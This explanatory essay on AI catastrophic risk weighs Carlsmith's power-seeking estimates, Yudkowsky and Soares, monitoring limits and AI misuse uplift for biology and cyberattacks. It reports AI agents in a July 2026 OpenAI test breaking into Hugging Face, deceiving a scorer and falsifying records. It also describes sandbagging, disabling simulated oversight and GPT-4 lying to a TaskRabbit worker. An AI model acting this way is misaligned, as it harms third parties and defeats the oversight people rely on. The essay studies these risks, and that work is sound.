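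| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%.

He cautions readers against relying too much on the numbers. The result ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used low and high estimates for every premise, and his own best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Multiplying many premises together can make the total too low, because people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain. The product is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. His estimate might instead be too high, since he admits that most of the people he discusses the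 subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

The table is most useful for finding where people disagree. In 2026, with companies competing to sell AI agents, a reader might put the first two premises at 100%. Carlsmith's other figures then give 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. A second reader might agree but expect safe systems to be nearly as easy to build as unsafe ones. Lowering the third premise to 10% for that reason gives about 2.5%. The two readers differ only on that premise, so they should be arguing about training and testing.

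Causing $1 trillion of damage is also a long way from disempowering humanity. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects that people would react to losses on that scale by recalling products, passing laws and perhaps signing treaties. Nuclear accidents helped turn countries away from nuclear power, even though it was useful.

He sees several ways the reaction could fail. Capabilities might grow too quickly for anyone to learn from the accidents. Safer methods might cost more, leaving cautious companies behind. A system might also behave well long after its release because trying to seize power isn't yet worth the risk of being caught. And unlike nuclear contamination, an AI might try to stop people from cleaning up the damage.

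### Yudkowsky and Soares: why no exception for humans?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are far more confident. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, they say that if people rush to build smarter-than-human AI, it will most likely consume the Earth's resources in pursuit of some goal and wipe people out in the process. They say the book's title does not express complete certainty. They compare it to a warning shouted at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him.

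Much of their confidence comes from the second step of the argument. In their view, training creates a tangle of internal machinery, and a more advanced AI would steer towards wherever those internal forces happened to balance, an outcome nobody would have chosen. They see a sign of this in current chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic users psychotic, which no developer wanted.

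In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the history of chickens to answer the suggestion that such an AI might keep people around because they were useful. Farmers who mainly cared about egg numbers kept hens in miserable conditions because that was cheapest. Breeders produced hens that laid faster, and some meat chickens now grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. Pressure for better treatment comes from people who care about the birds themselves.

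In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that things would probably still turn out horribly if an AI found people interesting or valued them as historical relics. They allow that a superintelligence could value everything humans need to flourish, but they think this is a small part of an enormous space of possibilities.

The chicken example is a good argument that being useful is poor protection, but a weaker argument for extinction, since there are billions of chickens. The argument from the enormous number of possible goals has the same problem as the theorem. A large number of bad goals makes a bad goal likely only if training picks among them more or less blindly. Yudkowsky and Soares think it comes close to that, and Thorstad thinks it doesn't. Counting goals can't settle this disagreement, but the behaviour of trained systems can provide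 some evidence.

### Intelligence is not power

Toby Walsh's doubts about planning permission and the courts concern the last step. In his article for the Australian Human Rights Institute, he says the paperclip story rests on confusing intelligence with power. The world is full of obstacles, including activists who stand in front of bulldozers, and even very intelligent people often cannot impose their will on everyone else.

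This is a strong objection to stories in which a lone machine starts with only a clever plan, because the machine would still need land, workers and permits.

But an AI could get many of these things from people. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion, threats, lobbying and regulatory capture as possible methods. Copies of one system might coordinate better than any human group. An AI could even gain much of its power peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want. Bostrom thought a superintelligence on an isolated computer might talk its keepers into releasing it.

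The system's owners would also remove many of the obstacles themselves. A company that wants a new factory hires lawyers and applies for planning permission. If an AI runs the company's operations, it uses the company's bank accounts, contracts and reputation, so the neighbours see an ordinary business expanding.

The danger could also come from many AIs rather than one supremely intelligent one. Cappelen and colleagues use the term "supernumerosity" for a future in which millions of AIs with roughly human ability control large parts of the economy and of weapons systems. Walsh's point that intelligence isn't power does little to rule out this scenario, because people would already have given the AIs power.

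Friction still matters a great deal. Carlsmith grants that new technology may need laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments, and he does not assume the AI would succeed. These delays would give people time to notice that something is wrong. But courts and protesters respond to what they can see, so a system that behaves well while it gains influence would avoid most of the friction Walsh describes.

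Safety then depends heavily on monitoring. Cappelen and colleagues argue that more powerful systems need more reliable safety mechanisms, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make them. Suppose a monitor catches 99.9% of dangerous attempts. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Whether one miss is fatal depends on what the system can do before anyone stops it. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss a related gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can monitor and interrupt. This gap may widen without disaster if the safeguards began with a large enough margin.

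### Might it care about people?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejects an earlier premise of the story. In an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, she says she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to our values, including our belief that killing everyone is wrong.

Carlsmith was not persuaded that intelligence alone would bring good values. If someone programs an AI to lose at chess, making it smarter will make it better at losing, but will not lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty.

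The way developers now build AI better supports Mitchell's view. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about right and wrong. In a story by Stuart Russell, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this. Its answer was that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and not to create needless harm. Thorstad concludes that we shouldn't assume a far more capable system would be so crude that it needed its goals stated as a simple formula.

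This seriously weakens the King Midas version of the disregard story, in which the machine takes a request literally, because current models can interpret "cure cancer" as people mean it. But an agent can understand what people want without wanting it too, as successful con artists do. And an answer to a hypothetical question is only weak evidence of how an agent would act if it had real power.

Yudkowsky and Soares stress this difference in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?* They agree that training on human text makes human ideas more prominent in an AI's thinking, but they say that learning to predict the word "kindness" doesn't make an AI pursue kindness in the sense people intend. That is a fair reply to the claim that data alone will make AI safe, though it doesn't show that training must fail. Carlsmith thought it plausible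 that penalising visible power-seeking during training would help a great deal.

A more hopeful version of the objection is that even slight concern for people might be enough for an AI to spare them. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a system that could use the rest might lose very little by leaving people their share.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "caring about us in the right way is a narrow target". They accept that humans care slightly about all sorts of things. For example, their book has a parable about aliens with strong views on the correct number of stones in a nest, and they expect at least one reader to bring forty-one stones home to prove a point. But they doubt that AIs pick up preferences from whatever their training text mentions. An AI's slight preference for something resembling people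 could also lead to a world that no person would choose.

Even an AI that could easily spare the Earth's sunlight would have another source of conflict with people, who could try to switch it off or build a competitor if left free. Preventing that might matter far more to its goals than the sunlight would. An AI with a little concern for people might therefore let them live but take away their ability to interfere. If so, that concern would do more to prevent extinction than to prevent disempowerment.

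### What the story needs from the AI and its owners

The AI must steadily pursue a long-term goal that more resources keep helping it achieve. A machine whose goal is exactly 100 paperclips has much less use for a second factory. Any concern the AI has for people must also be too weak to stop it. Thorstad describes two ways this could happen. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the system treats human disempowerment as far less bad than it is. In *rapid swamping*, it may count disempowerment as a serious loss, but its other goal can outweigh that loss. Suppose it scores human disempowerment at minus 1,000 and each new factory at plus 1, with no upper limit. It would then seize control if doing so brought more than 1,000 extra factories. Capping the total score for factories at 500 would remove that reason.

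For this to end in catastrophe, the developer's testing and oversight must also fail, and customers and governments must give the system money, tools and access to important infrastructure. When the first serious incidents occur, they must be unable or unwilling to take these back, perhaps because they now depend on the system or because a rival country is still using a similar one.

Cappelen and colleagues list four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming powerful enough, governments could ban the research, the systems' goals could be compatible with human survival, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Any one of these is enough, so the disregard story can come true only if all four fail. The failures may share a cause, which would make all four happening together more likely than multiplying their separate chances suggests.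 A race between countries, for example, makes a ban harder to agree on and leaves less time to work on the systems' goals and on monitoring.

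## Have AI systems disregarded what people wanted in practice?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, but they were trying to pass a test, and many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the test's rules before they joined in. This is probably the closest real events have come to the disregard story, and investigators have published an unusual amount about what the agents did and why.

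### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 hacking tasks. In each, an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a secret string of text, the "flag", as proof. The instructions ruled out any other way in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. It left off many of the safeguards in its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

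The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Over six days at OpenAI, they examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. As far as the investigators could tell, nobody had built the research model to misbehave.

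Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. On July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks found that it could leave messages in a software service that all the agents shared, and it asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By July 13, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents quickly worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. So they started several large projects to fool the scorer. One of these led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700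 agents took part in the attack.

Hugging Face locked the AI agents out on July 13. Agents then broke further into OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator access to a computing cluster, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew whose AI was responsible. It describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

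The agents gained nothing from it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its flag. The agents could therefore have submitted their answers on the first night and passed.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's motives, allowing more than one.

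| What the agent hoped to do | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| See what it could find | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the software it had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, so the exact counts are uncertain. But the rest of the evidence also makes it fairly clear that the agents were mainly trying to get a passing score.

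The agents also understood that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope and then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated to do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. When a different agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as permission.

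A few agents refused to take part, and some of them called the attack unethical. When one agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. That same agent had found the Hugging Face credentials. The agents still applied some ethical limits, but in odd places, and these limits rarely stopped them. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was going on, and no agent did so.

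As the theory of instrumental goals predicts, the agents collected credentials, computing power and internet access, which were useful for many purposes. They were much less concerned with staying switched on. Agents recruited others to run experiments that would probably end the volunteer's own run, and one request asked the volunteer to accept "permadeath". Some volunteers already believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did, so they had little to lose. Their willingness is hard to reconcile with a survival instinct, but the theory predicts it for an agent that values continued operation only as a means to something else.

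Nothing in the investigation suggests that the agents had a goal that would outlast the test, let alone one that required anyone to die. Each agent was trying to pass a task and gave too little weight to Hugging Face's interests when they got in the way. Even a limited goal, such as a passing score, can keep a system going after it has succeeded if it isn't sure that it has. The agents had the right flags almost from the start but kept attacking because they weren't sure the flags would count. A machine built to make exactly 100 paperclips might likewise build a second factory if it doubted its own count.

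OpenAI traces part of the problem to training. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training process rewarded some of this behaviour. Agents that OpenAI had trained to work in teams also began to find unauthorised ways of communicating. In both cases, training produced behaviour that nobody had chosen, and the systems were far more capable than the one that put a bucket over its head.

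The investigation had several weaknesses. It covered only July 7 to 13, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators could not run the main model, so they couldn't test what it would have done in other circumstances. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it had adopted the agents' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* said this method would "fail catastrophically" if the models were conspiring. These weaknesses make it harder to rule out worse motives on the agents' part, but they cast little doubt on the basic facts, since OpenAI's own account matches the investigators' on the cheating, the message board and the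 attack.

### Cheating in other tests

Agents had cheated in more ordinary tests before July. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a pre-release review of OpenAI's GPT-5, in which an AI system searched the model's reasoning for signs of trouble and found many cases of cheating. But METR judged that GPT-5 was probably not holding back its abilities on purpose, so the cheating did not appear to be part of a longer-term plan to look harmless.

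BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, summarizing METR's 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, reports that METR later collected 44 incidents in which agents deliberately went against what their users intended. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and acted deceptively. One agent was supposed to build a tool for a task in the programming language Rust. Instead, it packaged material taken from 17 C++ projects on the internet, and its score rose tenfold. In a coding test called MirrorCode, top agents secretly inspected the test cases or made up solutions.

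A collection of incidents can show that agents cheat when tasks are hard. To measure how often they cheat, researchers also need to count the runs without cheating. To find out what causes the cheating, they need to change one condition and compare the results.

One such comparison concerns *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Researchers give a model questions that measure a dangerous ability, with and without a warning that a high score will lead to restrictions on its release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models in some of these experiments score lower after the warning. In a related test, researchers told OpenAI's o3 that they might remove some of its knowledge if it did well. Its chain of thought discussed whether to "purposely degrade performance to avoid detection", but also whether the exercise was a test of its alignment. The lower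 scores are evidence that models can act on what they read about the consequences of a test, but they don't show whether a model would do the same in a situation it thought was real.

Before the Hugging Face incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, compared with the roughly 22% expected if agents had been equally likely to use the board whatever their task. Agents were therefore far more likely to seek unauthorised help when they had no honest way to succeed. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the unsolved tasks may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large.

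Afterwards, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the model either in the usual research set-up or with the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT set-up could reduce the attacks more than a hundredfold.

This is encouraging, and it suggests that the July agents behaved much worse than the same models would in an ordinary product. But how reassuring it is depends on the rate before the reduction. A hundredfold fall could be from 50% to 0.5%, or from 1% to 0.01%. At 0.5%, a company running 10,000 agents on similar tasks would still expect 50 of them to attack something.

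### Were these results staged?

Critics often say that researchers set AI systems up to misbehave and then announce the misbehavior. The best-known example supports this criticism. In March 2023, news spread that GPT-4 had hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* said that GPT-4 had deceived someone "in order to get what it wanted done".

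The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, ran the test and assigned GPT-4 the task it "wanted done". The prompt in the center's published transcript included the instruction "Your task is to hire a human to make a 2Captcha account for you". 2Captcha is a service that solves the puzzles. The researchers had also given the model a TaskRabbit account and, according to *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a debit card with $250 on it. Most readers of the popular version would have assumed that hiring someone was GPT-4's own idea.

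The lie is still interesting, because GPT-4 didn't need to invent a story about its eyesight to hire someone. But the researchers withheld the exact wording of their prompts, so readers can't tell from the transcript whether something else pushed GPT-4 to lie. The anecdote is almost worthless as evidence of an AI pursuing its own aims, but it is better evidence that a model might deceive a stranger while doing a job that people gave it.

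Some later experiments have a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. That instruction comes close to asking the models to disable oversight, though it explains the false statements less well.

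Other experiments avoid leading instructions but take place in settings too artificial to reveal much about the real world. Uuk and colleagues rated none of their 19 studies highly for how well its findings would carry over to real use. They called the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not an estimate of probability. They gave reward hacking the same rating, based on two studies. In one line of evidence, models that had learned simple ways to game a test went on, in rare cases, to tamper with their own reward. The evidence on situational awareness was slightly negative on balance, because a model that appears to know about itself may only be repeating memorised text.

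Uuk and colleagues think their selection of studies probably favours striking results, which makes the modest rating more informative. But they point out that nobody can responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. Critics who accept only realistic evidence may therefore have to wait until an accident provides it.

The Hugging Face incident was an accident of this kind, but it falls outside their review, which covers models released up to the middle of 2025. The objection to the TaskRabbit story does not apply to it, because the agents did what their instructions prohibited and the victim was a real company that had not agreed to take part. Some agents explicitly recognised that they were attacking a third party, so they can't all have thought it was a game.

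The situation was still unusual, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something, reduced their safeguards and given many of them impossible tasks. Another commenter on LessWrong argued that ExploitGym's impossible tasks practically invite cheating and that researchers should retire it. That would make sense if the aim were to measure hacking ability. But people also give AI agents impossible tasks in ordinary work, usually without knowing it, and a better benchmark won't fix an agent that responds by breaking into somebody else's computers.

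### Does any of this amount to loss of control?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". The report defines loss of control as cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It adds that experts disagree widely about how likely such cases are.

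Five months later, observers were calling the Hugging Face incident the first real-world case of loss of control, Booth reports. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the observers used the term more loosely. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access and OpenAI stopped the runs, so people never lost control in July by the February definition. But OpenAI arguably did lose control for several days by the definition that Uuk and colleagues use, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

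The February report lists three conditions for the more severe kind. A system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. The incident is relevant to each condition in a different way.

The agents showed more capability than those in the report's laboratory examples. They found previously unknown security flaws, kept projects going for days and divided the work among hundreds of participants. They also learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. At least 96 of the transcripts contain such falsifications, though all the ones Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. The agents often coordinated poorly, overwriting one another's work and ignoring requests to pause.

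The evidence on harmful tendencies is more mixed. The agents were willing to harm a company to pass a test, but they aimed their deception almost entirely at the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. The clearest was a malicious change to Hugging Face's code that an agent had labelled as routine diagnostics. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' credentials, some of the remaining agents reported this to the message board or simply decided to wait, whereas a system determined to resist human control would presumably have tried harder.

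Lapses in OpenAI's oversight gave the agents the opportunity to get into Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed the agents' messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the first security response in July weren't made aware of the significance of this. The company already had a system for monitoring chains of thought, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The disregard story depends on a failure of oversight, and this case shows that such a failure can happen at a leading developer for ordinary reasons.

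Official assessments have changed little since. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated that current abilities were insufficient for loss of control, but it cited the February report for this, so this isn't a new assessment. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, a scientific panel advising the United Nations instead stressed in its preliminary report that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

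The February judgement probably still holds for an irreversible loss of control. The margin is harder to estimate, partly because the outside investigation stopped at July 13. The agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's cluster six days later, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the agents used it.

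## Could people use AI to kill on a catastrophic scale?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were disobeying their instructions. In the misuse story, the AI can be perfectly obedient, because the danger comes from the person giving the instructions. The story has five steps:

1. **Motive.** Somebody wants to kill a very large number of people.
2. **Missing capability.** The would-be killer lacks something the attack requires, such as expert knowledge.
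3. **Help.** An AI system provides it.
4. **Attack.** The killer obtains the materials, does the practical work and carries out the plan.
5. **Failed defences.** Nobody stops the attack in time, and doctors, engineers or emergency services cannot contain the damage afterwards.

Even a system with flawless goals could provide the third step, so developers have to build systems that refuse some users.

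An AI system's *uplift* is how much more a person can do with it than with the other tools available. If an AI answers a dangerous question that a library book also answers, the uplift is close to zero. The uplift may be large if the AI helps someone work out why an experiment keeps failing, even if it reveals no secrets.

### A small fraction of a large number

Suppose that one in a million people who know enough to make a serious attempt at a catastrophic attack would attempt one. If 10,000 people know enough, the expected number of attackers is 0.01. If AI raises the number of people who know enough to a million, and the same share would attack, the expected number of attackers is 1. Assuming that people decide independently, the chance that at least one person attacks rises from about 1% to about 63%.

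Most attempts would probably fail. If one attacker in ten can do the practical work, and the police catch half of those before they strike, the million capable people produce 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 expected attacks. AI could also help more attackers do the practical work. If three in ten could do it, the expected number of attacks would rise to 0.15. If the police then caught nine in ten instead of half, it would fall to 0.03.

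These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real rate of attackers. The rate may also differ between experts and newcomers. Years of scientific training might deter impulsive people, in which case the newcomers would be more dangerous on average.

Biological attacks are so rare that it is hard to say whether a lack of knowledge is what prevents more of them. US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the publication that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Amodei worries that there may be many people like the loner in his essay, and that one of them will eventually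 kill millions if AI makes it easy.

### Lone attackers, groups and states

Lone attackers far outnumber states but are much weaker. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled a biological attack as a series of independent steps to see which kind of attacker is more likely to complete them all. In their model, a powerful actor is the more likely culprit when an attack takes many steps, but weaker actors can quickly become more likely as the number of steps falls.

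As an invented example, suppose that a state programme succeeds at each step 90% of the time and a lone attacker 20% of the time, and that there are 1,000 lone attackers for every state programme.

| Steps needed | Expected successes, one state programme | Expected successes, 1,000 lone attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.9⁶ = 0.53 | 1,000 × 0.2⁶ = 0.064 |
| Three | 0.9³ = 0.73 | 1,000 × 0.2³ = 8 |

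With six steps, an attack is about eight times as likely to come from the state as from the lone attackers. If AI handles three of the steps, an attack is about eleven times as likely to come from the lone attackers as from the state. But the example assumes that the steps are equally hard. If nearly everyone fails at one step, help with the others changes little.

States also have different motives. They usually want to win a war or deter one, and a disease may spread to their own population. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, judged in 2024 that states were unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. But it also noted the enormous Soviet weapons programme and current US concern about four countries. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a precedent from the Second World War, when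 Japan used plague to cause an epidemic in China. A state with its own virologists has much less need for a chatbot's basic advice, so evidence that AI does little for novices is almost no guide to what it could do for a weapons laboratory.

Groups fall in between. Aum Shinrikyo had enough money and skill to make sarin but bungled the release. Transformer reports that a more competent attack could have killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, says researchers understand this operational side of an attack less well than the laboratory work, which most tests of AI measure. A model could therefore do badly on those tests and still help a group that was already past the laboratory stage.

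Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson complained in Time that AI companies and researchers focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and dangerously little on states and terrorist groups. The research on uplift largely supports their complaint, since its biggest studies are about novices.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with hands-on biology. The researchers, mainly at the nonprofit Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

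Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. Three of these (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 experts in biosecurity or virology and 30 superforecasters (people with excellent records at prediction) before the results came out. Almost all the respondents expected novices to do better than they did, and AI to help much more than it did.

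| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast in the survey | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The trial found no significant difference, but nine successes in total are too few to show much. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

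Partial progress gives a better idea of AI's effect. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but a tenfold increase is very unlikely.

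The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but did worse with the DNA task, where they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

In some ways, the trial was easier than a real attack would be. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything, hide from anyone or combine the tasks into one project. Developers had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

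In other ways, the study may underestimate what AI could do. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never showed the AI a picture of their work, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The main earlier evidence came from much smaller studies, such as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

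### Why exam results mislead in both directions

These modest results came from models that already excelled at biology exams. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as one of the trial's co-authors writes in an essay for METR (2026).

AI can also help novices a great deal with biology work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have scored higher with more time.

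The two studies tested different things. An exam question gives the novice a clearly stated problem in the right technical language, and somebody else marks the answer. In a laboratory, beginners need manual skill, and they have to notice the problem, describe it and recognise when the AI is wrong. Even a very reliable adviser may not be enough for a long project. If a procedure has 20 stages and a person gets each one right 90% of the time, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

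Exams can also understate how useful AI is. Many tests allow a model only one answer, but a determined user can keep asking for hours, compare several models and tell them what happened when a suggestion failed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices who had access to them. The novices weren't using all of the models' ability, and a more skilled user might use more of it.

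Better software could help unskilled users too. Specialised programs that predict or design proteins are currently hard to use without training. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people to ask AI agents to run these programs and explain the results in ordinary language. Models may also become able to improve laboratory methods themselves. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), changes proposed by GPT-5 made one method of copying DNA 79 times as efficient. The study did not measure what a novice could do with the improved method, but the improvement was in the same broad area where models had given the trial's participants little help a few months earlier.

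### What developers concluded about their own models

AI companies became less willing to rule out serious biological uplift between 2025 and 2026. In Anthropic's trials, Claude 4 gave novices notable help with plans for acquiring biological weapons, according to Zhang and colleagues. This contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, Transformer reports. Two months later, Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.6 under the stricter safeguards, but said it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

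Transformer also describes exercises in which Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to get help with biological threats from the companies' models. The models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery, missing details and poor strategic judgement. This fits the laboratory trial reasonably well and suggests that someone who already knows some biology could get more help from the same model than a novice could.

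These assessments come from companies that benefit from making their products sound powerful, but stricter safeguards annoy customers, so a company has a reason not to adopt them for show. The safeguards are best read as precautions, because a developer that cannot rule out a danger has not shown that a novice could complete an attack.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Many threat models for misuse also include cyberattacks, but these do not usually kill people directly. To cause a catastrophe, attackers would have to disable systems that people need to survive, such as power, water or hospitals, in many places and for so long that repairs came too late.

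An alarm in October 2026 tested part of that chain. Researchers had used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used on a huge number of web servers. Security teams nicknamed the flaws PHP2Shell and feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them faster than organisations could repair their servers.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the first attempts came on October 17, four days before the official patches. Mass attempts began shortly after the patches came out. The internet company Cloudflare had counted millions by October 22, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had yet worked, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Banks in Japan nevertheless went offline.

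Four days later, there was still no widespread exploitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful break-ins at decoy servers that a researcher had set up to be easier to attack. One security company also withdrew its statement that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

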